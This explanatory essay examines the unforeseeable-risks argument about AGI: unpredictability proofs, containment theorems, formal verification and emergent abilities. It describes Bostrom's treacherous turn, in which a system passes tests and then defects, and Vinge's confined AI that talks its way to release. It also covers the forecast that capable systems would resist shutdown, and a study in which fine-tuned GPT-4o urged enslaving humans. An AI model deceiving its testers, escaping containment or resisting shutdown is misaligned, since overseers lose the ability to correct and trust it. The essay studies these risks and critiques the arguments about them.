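# Unforeseeable risks of artificial general intelligence: the argument for responsible development and its critics

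## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is an AI system that performs about as well as people across most intellectual tasks. Defenders of the unforeseeable-risks argument think such a system could do severe harm in ways nobody can predict, and they conclude that developers should build it only under strict conditions. Mathematicians and computer scientists have put forward parts of this argument since the 1950s. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly endorsed its most alarming claim, that AI could cause human extinction. Other researchers dismiss that claim as speculation.

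### The basic terms

Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Neither this term nor AGI has a sharp threshold, because AI systems do not improve evenly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the systems they surveyed could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image. So people may well disagree about whether a given system has reached human level. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term refers to newer models as they overtake older ones.

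An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious, and the fault can be small or large. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate treated "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" as synonyms, and proposed using "existential" only for extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilization or an inescapable dystopia. His broader sense fits the unforeseeable-risks argument better, because that argument is about outcomes nobody can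 undo.

Much of the argument rests on how developers make these systems. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as refusing a payment if the balance is below zero. Developers of frontier models instead use deep learning, which starts with a network of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The developers run examples through the network, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compare its output with the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network responds to patterns that no one entered by hand. In an image model, as Bengio and colleagues explain, the early layers may detect edges and the deeper ones whole faces. The developers know the training procedure, the data and the final weights, but the weights have no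 labels to show what they do. Researchers still understand the inner workings of these models poorly, and the models sometimes gain abilities that nobody predicted.

### The argument in four steps

1. Nobody can list beforehand what a human-level system will do.
2. Some of the unlisted outcomes could be severe and irreversible.
3. Careless development removes the checks that would catch such outcomes in time.
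4. Developers should therefore build such systems only under stated conditions.

"Careless development" means building or releasing a system without adequate tests, limits, monitoring and ways to stop it, given the uncertainty about it. The conditions in the conclusion are roughly these safeguards, though people who accept the argument disagree considerably about how demanding they should be.

Critics can reject any step of the argument. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks people can still make useful predictions about what the system will do, if only by ruling out what the laws of physics forbid; Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes him at length before disagreeing with him. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has questioned the claim about severity, calling the idea of AI systems escaping control and destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Critics can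 also answer the claim about missing checks by denying that much depends on a developer's carelessness, because people will have many later chances to step in (Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument). Someone who accepts every step can still reject the conclusion because they think the conditions would do more harm than good.

The opening premise supports the argument only if it means that the list of *severe* outcomes is incomplete, and that nobody knows how incomplete. The looser claim that nobody can list every consequence beforehand is true of almost anything, including the printing press or a new company, and few people would demand strict conditions on that ground alone. Even the stricter reading supports the conclusion only together with the claims about irreversibility and missing checks, because surprises that people can notice and repair are an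 ordinary part of engineering.

The argument also needs a rule for weighing a possible disaster against the benefits that caution would delay, because its first three steps describe how things are and its last is about what developers should do. One candidate is the precautionary principle, under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

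### Risk, uncertainty and ambiguity

"We don't know what will happen" can describe three quite different conditions.

In a situation of risk, people know the possible outcomes and their odds. Someone who bets on red at a European roulette wheel wins on 18 of the 37 pockets. She can't know whether she will win a given spin, but she can calculate her expected loss.

The economist Frank Knight described what is now called Knightian uncertainty in 1921. People face it when they can name the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. Suppose a man lends a friend money to open a café. The friend will repay all of it, some of it or none of it. But this café, with this owner on this street, has never existed before, so any figure the lender gives for his chance of repayment is little better than a guess.

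Under deep ambiguity, the list of possible outcomes is itself incomplete. Suppose a parent childproofs a house before a toddler's visit by covering the sockets and gating the stairs, and the child then finds a hazard nobody listed. Putting more effort into the list helps somewhat, but having an adult stay in the room helps more, because that works even when the list is incomplete.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that frontier AI belongs largely under deep ambiguity, and they contrast it with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is. Trials can then show how often the drug causes it at a given dose. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make this possible. With AI, analysts do not yet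 know what all the side effects would be, and they cannot assign probabilities to events they have no way of describing. An analyst can add a category for "anything else" and give it, say, a 5% chance, but she cannot estimate how much damage the events in it would do.

Some dangers from AI are foreseeable. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An AI-assisted biological attack belongs to the second group, because analysts can describe it and debate its likelihood. The unforeseeable-risks argument gets its distinctive force from the third group, whose size is inherently unknown. This makes the argument hard to confirm or refute, and skeptics can reasonably object to both.

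### Misuse and misalignment

Harm from AI can begin with a person or with the system, and the two cases call for different protections. Misuse means that somebody deliberately uses a working system to cause harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and colleagues used an AI system built for finding medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The system did what its operators asked. It makes sense to guard against misuse by restricting who can use a system and which requests it will carry out.

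An AI system can behave in misaligned ways without anyone intending harm. The traditional illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and could no longer eat. An honest user with an ordinary request could face the same problem if the system pursues something other than what the user meant. Vetting users doesn't prevent this, so the protection has to come from training, limits on what the system can access, and people who monitor it and can stop it.

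Unforeseen abilities matter for misuse as well as misalignment, because a criminal may discover what a model can do before its developer does. But the argument usually concerns misalignment. Writers who fear misaligned AI tend to make a fairly definite forecast, that a capable system would resist being switched off because staying in operation helps with nearly any aim. This seems to conflict with the claim that nobody can foresee what such a system will do. The usual answer is that broad tendencies can be predictable even when detailed actions are not. A novice playing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's next move, but can be fairly sure who will win. This answer is coherent, but anyone who gives it accepts that some important facts about advanced AI are predictable, and a critic may then ask why the reassuring ones should not be.

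### From Turing to the 2023 statement

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, contributed the idea that machines might overtake their makers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes his 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) reproduces another passage from that year, in which Turing considered turning off the power "at strategic moments" but thought humans would feel greatly humbled even if this kept the machines subservient. Both passages are about who would end up in charge, and neither depends on anyone failing to foresee what the machines would do.

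That idea came from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics that could be quite unforeseen.

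Wiener then argued that speed makes machines harder to control. A fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing, so being able to switch it off helps little if nobody knows when to do so. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His more serious case was a machine that learns to conduct nuclear war from war games, because nobody can train it on real ones. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine could win on points even if the country did not survive. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". He also rejected as naive the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers,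 the better. His four-page article contains all four steps of the modern argument.

The statistician I. J. Good explained how the difficulty could compound. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, declined even to guess what design principles the later machines would follow. The first would be the last invention people need ever make, he added, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers on AI risk quote that proviso constantly. They less often quote the opening of Good's abstract, where he claims that human survival depends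 on building such a machine *early*. The man who described the runaway thought that delay was the greater danger. (He also thought the machine would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century.)

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, centered his case on unpredictability. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which "our models must be discarded". He thought the event that triggered it might surprise even the researchers responsible. He doubted that confinement would work, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He also didn't expect governments to prevent the singularity, because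 every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Vinge is therefore difficult to cite in defense of the argument, since he shared its fear but doubted that its conditions would hold. He did think people could still influence how things began.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that the future beyond that point is so hard to predict. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, he suggested that the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence would largely determine what the world became, and that people could form reasonable hypotheses about those values. His main addition to the argument concerned testing. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which automation has become safer for years as it has become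 smarter, and the researchers on a new project act sensibly at every step. They test their system in isolation, its behavior grows steadily more reassuring, and they release it, with fatal results. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which the system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way.

A system can reach that turn without planning to deceive anyone from the outset. Bostrom imagines one that aims to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving good answers and earning money, but once it is capable enough, it implants electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The earlier test results were all accurate, and none of them revealed the danger. A skeptic can fairly object that a safe system and a treacherous one would both behave well in tests, so no such result could ever count against the story. But if so, passing the tests is also weak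 evidence that a system is safe, which was Bostrom's point.

The Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on May 30, 2023, contained no argument. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble more than twice as long explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. Its contribution was its signatories, who, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. Because the statement is so short, one could sign it while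 believing that the danger was entirely foreseeable, or that it came only from terrorists. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, came closer to the unforeseeable-risks argument that day when he said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and called for guardrails so that AI would not catch people off guard in the same way. The parallel is odd, because epidemiologists had been warning of a pandemic for decades and governments were still unprepared.

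## Can anyone predict what a more intelligent system will do?

People fail to predict what AI systems will do partly because they don't yet understand them well, and more research could change that. Some writers go further and claim that nobody could ever predict the behavior of a system more intelligent than themselves, however much they learned about it. If they are right, no future discovery could overturn the first premise of the unforeseeable-risks argument. They defend the claim with an argument about what intelligence is and theorems about what computer programs can decide.

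### Vinge's Principle

An author cannot work out what a character far cleverer than himself would do. Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when writing fiction. He never wrote the story he called "important", a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell began his rejection letter, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, opens with Vinge's account of this.

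According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play those moves and would be as good at chess as the program. Its programmers were not that good, so they could not have predicted its moves. The principle does not apply to tic-tac-toe, because many children know the best reply to every move and no superhuman player could surprise them.

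One reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could, technically, predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is correct, though Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who managed one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce a single second of its search. A second copy of the computer could do the work as quickly as the original. Running a copy is less helpful for predicting a system that acts in the world, because the copy needs the same inputs as the original, and those inputs include whatever people do in response to the system.

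Deep Blue's opponents couldn't predict its exact moves, but they knew it would probably win. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the way people become less sure of a program's next move, and surer of the result, as the program gets stronger. In one thought experiment, Deep Blue's opponent estimates on every turn how likely it is to choose each legal move. If there are 20 moves and she has no idea which it will pick, she can give each one 5%. Another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, and her position is worse than she believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

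She can predict the result because she knows that Deep Blue's programmers gave it the goal of winning. The developers of a frontier model instead adjust its weights until its outputs look right, and several different aims might produce the same outputs. So Vingean uncertainty is comforting only to the extent that people know what a system is aiming at. Even without knowing that, they may be able to predict something. In Arbital's example, someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could infer that they carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the machine was for. People might similarly make the worrying prediction that a capable system would gather resources, which is an instrumental goal because it helps with almost any other aim.

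Vinge's Principle applies only to systems more intelligent than the people predicting them, so it does not show that a human-level system would be unpredictable. But a system that is at human level overall may be far above it in some fields, as Deep Blue was in chess. Yampolskiy also quotes the suggestion that an AI less competent than people could still surprise them by searching among options that people find hard to explore.

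### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned the chess reasoning into a proof about superintelligence. By unpredictability he means that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its ultimate goals. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person *can* accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
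2. That person could then make the same decisions herself.
3. This would make her as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
5. The supposition is therefore false.

Making the same decisions as the system implies being equally intelligent only if a person can predict *all* of its decisions. A man who knows that his doctor always recommends rest for a sprained ankle can predict that recommendation, and could make it himself, without being as good at medicine as the doctor. So the proof rules out only a person who predicts every decision correctly. It still allows for someone who is right 99% of the time, or who is wrong about many things but right about whether the system will attack anyone.

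Yampolskiy has since made much the same criticism himself. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such proofs, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) note that his unpredictability proof relies on a definition of superhuman intelligence that it never states. They add that the proof does not rule out predictions that are imperfect but precise enough to be useful, and they ask how much predictability would be sufficient. In the original paper, Yampolskiy had already accepted that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He suggested measuring unpredictability by how far observers must revise their beliefs once they see what the system did. As a rough guide, he expects the surprise to grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence. If so, a system slightly more capable than its makers would be only slightly harder to predict.

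His proof that such systems are unpredictable does not by itself establish his further conclusion, that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". No human can predict the moves of a modern chess program, yet everyone can be sure that it will not injure its opponent, because all it can do is name a move. It is harder to be sure that a system with access to the internet or a laboratory will do no harm, because it can affect much more.

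### What people can still predict

In the comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Nick Bostrom gave examples of predictions he would make with reasonable confidence. He thought a superintelligence would start to colonize space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if there were several competing agents, economic theory would predict some of their behavior. Michael Nielsen suggested ruling out whatever physics forbids, which gives narrower but firmer predictions. For example, no amount of intelligence should allow anyone to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

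Most of this is of little use to an engineer deciding whether to release a system next week, because the laws of physics permit many disasters. Known limits also help least in fields that people understand poorly, such as human psychology. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that the mind is complicated, that many of its workings are unknown, and that the tricks people have found for exploiting it often came as a surprise. It would be rash to set firm limits on what a sufficiently clever persuader could talk people into.

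A more promising idea is to predict in less detail. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. This seems to be true of some cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change color according to the colors of their neighbors. Their rules can be simple and still produce patterns that nobody knows how to calculate by a shortcut. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who looked for coarser versions of such systems that would reproduce their large-scale behavior without the small-scale details. They found that an irreducible process can still be predictable at the coarser level.

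People rely on a coarse description when they predict that a kettle will boil without tracking its molecules. This works because the motions of the molecules average out. An agent's actions may not, since it chooses them all to serve the same goal. The harm may also lie in a detail that the coarse description leaves out, such as one payment among thousands. So the result shows that some irreducible processes can be predicted in some respects, but it does not show that anyone has a coarse description of AI systems that keeps the details that matter.

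### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The case from mathematics starts with the halting problem, the task of writing a checker that can examine any computer program and its input and always report correctly whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such checker can exist.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, use a story about a librarian to explain why no program can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. The librarian makes a catalog that states whether each book will have a sequel. One author has promised to look up his own book and do the opposite. If the catalog lists a sequel, he will retire, and if it lists none, he will start writing one. Whatever she enters for that book will be wrong. A programmer can defeat a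 halting checker in the same way, by writing a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the checker answers "finishes", the program loops forever, and if it answers "runs forever", the program stops at once.

Rice's theorem extends this result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behavior and others lack it, such as printing the letter X at some point, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behavior.

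In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same reasoning to harm. Suppose a harm checker could decide whether running any given program would harm people. For any program T, one could then write a larger program that runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and carries out a harmful instruction if T finishes. The larger program would harm people only if T finishes, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the harm checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that nobody can build a perfect containment system for a superintelligence, because it would need a harm checker. They add that by Rice's theorem no general procedure could even determine whether a machine *was* superintelligent.

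The mathematics is sound, but it concerns a checker that works on every possible program, and people can still check particular ones. A program that prints "hello" and stops, for example, is clearly harmless. One of the paper's own examples now supports this reply. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols before it stops as any program of its size can, and no general method can identify them all. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best five-state program known ran for 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether it was a busy beaver because about 40 others might or might not run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that it was.

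Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment very strictly. Their system must block all harmful programs and allow all others. A more cautious system could block every program that nobody had proved safe. It would block many harmless programs too, but no theorem shows that such a system is impossible.

These theorems assume unlimited memory. Critics sometimes object that real computers have limited memory and therefore only finitely many states. This is true but of little practical help, because a machine with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, far more than anyone could examine. Melo and colleagues also point out that the computer doing the checking would have to be much larger than the one it checked.

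A better objection is that the theorems apply equally to word processors, so they give no reason to worry more about advanced AI. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Brcic and Yampolskiy make a similar point about a related proof that humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence. The proof holds for any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even for a person's control of himself. They conclude that logical impossibility results of this kind rule out 100% guarantees. Some researchers still draw a stronger conclusion. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, for instance, uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any AI powerful enough will behave unpredictably. But a computer that can run every program can also run predictable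 ones, so proving that no method works for every program does not show that a particular program is unpredictable.

### Building only what people can verify

Melo and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in 2024, accept the theorems and conclude that, since nobody can check an arbitrary system, developers should build systems that they can check. Developers would start with a few components that they have proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that they have proved to preserve it. They could make infinitely many different systems this way, all with that property.

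Melo and colleagues are most interested in whether a system is certain to stop. An ordinary neural network carries out a fixed number of calculations and always finishes, but an AI agent runs a model in a loop, acting, observing the result and acting again, and it might never finish. Melo and colleagues would force the agent to stop after a set number of steps. Once a system is certain to finish, another program, which they call a judge, can inspect each output and replace anything it rejects with a safe stock reply. They concede that this does not solve the alignment problem. Somebody still has to write the judge, and that is the main difficulty.

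Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this approach. Formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program meets a written requirement, was available only for "highly restricted classes of programs", and they cited train scheduling as a typical use. They thought it would be useless for a superintelligence, which would need to run unrestricted programs and take in the state of the world.

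The range of programs that people can verify has grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, working with a company called Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that other programs use. Google's OSS-Fuzz project was already testing these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program vast numbers of odd inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Fuzzing can reveal problems only with the inputs it tries. Claude wrote proofs that *no* input would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). An input of nearly that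 size contains about half a billion bits, so nobody could try all the possibilities. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs that turned up.

Nobody needs to read the 180 million lines of proofs that Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, because a small program called a proof checker goes through each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if an AI system makes things up while writing a proof, because the checker will reject the proof and the system will have to try again. Vinge's Principle holds here, in that no engineer could have predicted those lines. People can still rely on the proofs because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one.

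Google DeepMind did something similar in November 2026 with the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about that code, without changing it to make it easier to verify. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, which people have to get right because the checker does not verify them.

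### Why "harmless" is harder to specify

Claude's proofs are about conventional software and establish nothing about Claude. Size is one obstacle to a similar proof about an AI model, but a deeper one is that someone must state a property exactly before anyone can prove that a system has it. A memory error is fairly easy to state. For example, one occurs when a program writes to an address outside the memory set aside for it, which depends only on what is happening inside the machine.

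Whether a program's answer causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. A system that explains how to disable a smoke alarm could give the same answer to an electrician and an arsonist. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Alfonseca and colleagues could leave these problems aside because they assumed an explicit instruction, HarmHumans, written in the program's own language. Real programming languages have no such instruction for a checker to look for.

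Every proof also depends on a model of the program's surroundings. Claude's proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. As EconoTimes notes, they do not show that the libraries have no other bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that choosing the right specification and assumptions is the hard part now that AI has made proofs easy to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in that part staying difficult, but independent programmers make the same complaint. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but still warns that formally verified systems can have bugs. To prove that a general AI system was harmless, someone would need a model of all the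 people it might affect, including their reactions to things nobody has thought of yet. The specification would be incomplete because the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

Narrower requirements are much easier to write down. Developers can state exactly that a system must never spend more than $100 or send data to an unapproved address. In principle, they could prove that the conventional software around the model enforces these limits, and the proof would hold however clever or strange the model was. But it would cover only the dangers that somebody had thought to restrict.

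### Unpredictable and dangerous

The strong claim is therefore true only in a limited form. People cannot foresee every action of a system more intelligent than they are, and no single method can check every program. Neither fact shows that anyone's list of severe outcomes is incomplete. To show that, defenders of the unforeseeable-risks argument need evidence about the systems developers build, which have surprised their makers many times.

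An unpredictable system need not be dangerous. A shuffled deck of cards is unpredictable and harmless, and a landmine is dangerous because it does exactly what its makers expect. Patients consult doctors because they can't predict the advice. The comparison with RandomBlue suggests that when a highly capable system does something unexpected, it has probably found a better way to achieve its goal. That would be excellent news if the goal were to find a cure for malaria. Whether the surprise is welcome depends on the system's goal and what it has the power to affect, and neither can be inferred from Vinge's Principle or Rice's theorem.

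## How often do AI systems surprise the people who build them?

Large language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. Before training one, developers can estimate quite accurately how well it will do this. Its average error, called the pre-training loss, falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. Developers find it harder to predict which tasks the finished model will be able to do and how it will behave. No one keeps a record of how often they get this right, so the rate of surprises is unknown. But researchers have studied a few surprises closely enough to judge whether anyone could have predicted them.

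### Sudden jumps and smooth curves

An emergent ability is one that weaker models lack and stronger models have without being specifically trained for it. Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the term in 2022 and claimed that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of a three-digit addition test. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

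In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that such jumps could come from how researchers scored the models. A sum with one wrong digit counts as a failure, just like a sum with three. When they scored each digit instead, larger models got steadily more digits right, Quanta Magazine reported in 2024. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer blames the illusion on "the programmers' choice of metric".

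Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model must get every one right, and its mistakes are independent. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete the task about 1% of the time (0.80^20). At 85% per step, it will succeed about 4% of the time, at 90% about 12%, and at 95% about 36%. Each improvement is five points per step, but the first raises the task success rate by about 3 points and the last by about 24.

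The same reasoning makes the addition results much less surprising. If a sum has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The middle model was also about twice the size of the smallest, while the largest was 13 times the size of the middle one, so the biggest improvement should be between the middle and largest models.

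The jumps are still real, since a criminal who needs all 20 steps of a cyberattack to work gets little from a model that manages 18. The reply shows that someone who had measured the separate steps could have predicted the change, but this helps only if developers know which steps to measure before the ability arrives.

Better scoring does not remove every tipping point. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same collection of text and gave them 12 tests. On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the pre-training loss fell. The other four consisted of exam questions and math problems in English and Chinese. On these, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they steadily improved. For the exam questions, Du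 and colleagues also measured the probability that each model gave to the right answer, which can rise by any small amount, and the tipping point was still there. (Another continuous measure began to improve earlier, but they doubt that it always reflects progress on the task.)

Someone who had tested only models with a loss above the threshold Du and colleagues found would have seen flat performance and had no reason to expect a rise. But the threshold held for every model size they examined, so once they had found it, they could have used it to predict when the next model trained on the same text would start to improve.

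A gradual rise in average performance can also hide abrupt changes in individual training runs. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes models that differ only in their random starting weights but fall into two groups, those that acquire an ability and those that don't.

Part of the dispute is about the word "emergence". Krakauer and colleagues object that in physics emergence makes things *easier* to predict, because an engineer can describe a fluid by its pressure and mass without tracking its molecules. They think "learning" adequately describes most of what happens in language models. Havlík (2025) defends the term "emergence" in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, citing a finding that changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth can alter a network as much as choosing all new starting weights. This is excellent evidence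 that nobody can predict the details of a trained network, but much weaker evidence about its abilities, because networks with different details may have similar abilities.

### Forecasting one ability

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when individual training runs would produce induction, here meaning the ability to continue a repeated passage the way it went the first time. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, a model with this ability will predict "Dalloway". Researchers already knew that a simpler component, which keeps track of the word before each word, tends to form first. Howe used the formation of this component as a warning that induction would follow.

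The main experiment involved 30 small models that were identical except for their random starting points. In all of them the component formed before the ability, typically 975 training steps earlier, or about 15% of the training. The models that formed the component earliest were almost exactly the ones that acquired the ability earliest. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' notice, when the ability was already appearing. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted window in 10 out of 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 out of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

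Howe also tested for false alarms, since an alarm that always went off would catch every case too. The test used 33 runs in which the ability could not form, either because the training text contained no repetition or because the network had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in the ordinary languages. Howe then designed a language to cause false alarms, in which knowing the previous word was useful even without induction. In that language, the alarm went off in all 10 runs where the ability could not form. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the ability in the model's output, gave no false alarms in either kind of language.

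The models had only two layers, and Howe did the work on a single consumer graphics card. The 975-step delay also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. Halving the rate more than doubled the delay, so Howe expressed the timing as a proportion instead, with the alarm coming about 84% of the way to the ability. Howe says the method would be hard to use on frontier models because most worrying abilities have no known precursor, and a company that trains a frontier model once has no blocked runs for comparison.

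Somebody also has to name an ability before anyone can watch for it, and larger experiments won't remove that limit. A method like Howe's can reduce uncertainty about *when* a listed ability will arrive, but it can't help predict abilities that nobody thought to list.

### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley's team came across the best-known surprise in model behavior by accident. According to his account in *On Emergent Misalignment*, a roundup of early reactions, the team had trained models to write insecure code for a different project, about whether models can describe their own learned behavior. When the team asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team decided to check whether the scores were accurate.

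In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on a narrow set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired an ordinary request for programming help with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As they expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new requests.

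The fine-tuned model also gave strange answers to questions unrelated to programming. In some it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology. In response to a complaint about a husband, it suggested a hitman. Betley and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions many times and used another model to score the answers for alignment, excluding any that made no sense. They classed 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

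They used several controls to narrow down the cause:

- Models fine-tuned on *secure* code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough.
- Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code did not either, if the user in the examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class.
- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model usually went on refusing such requests.

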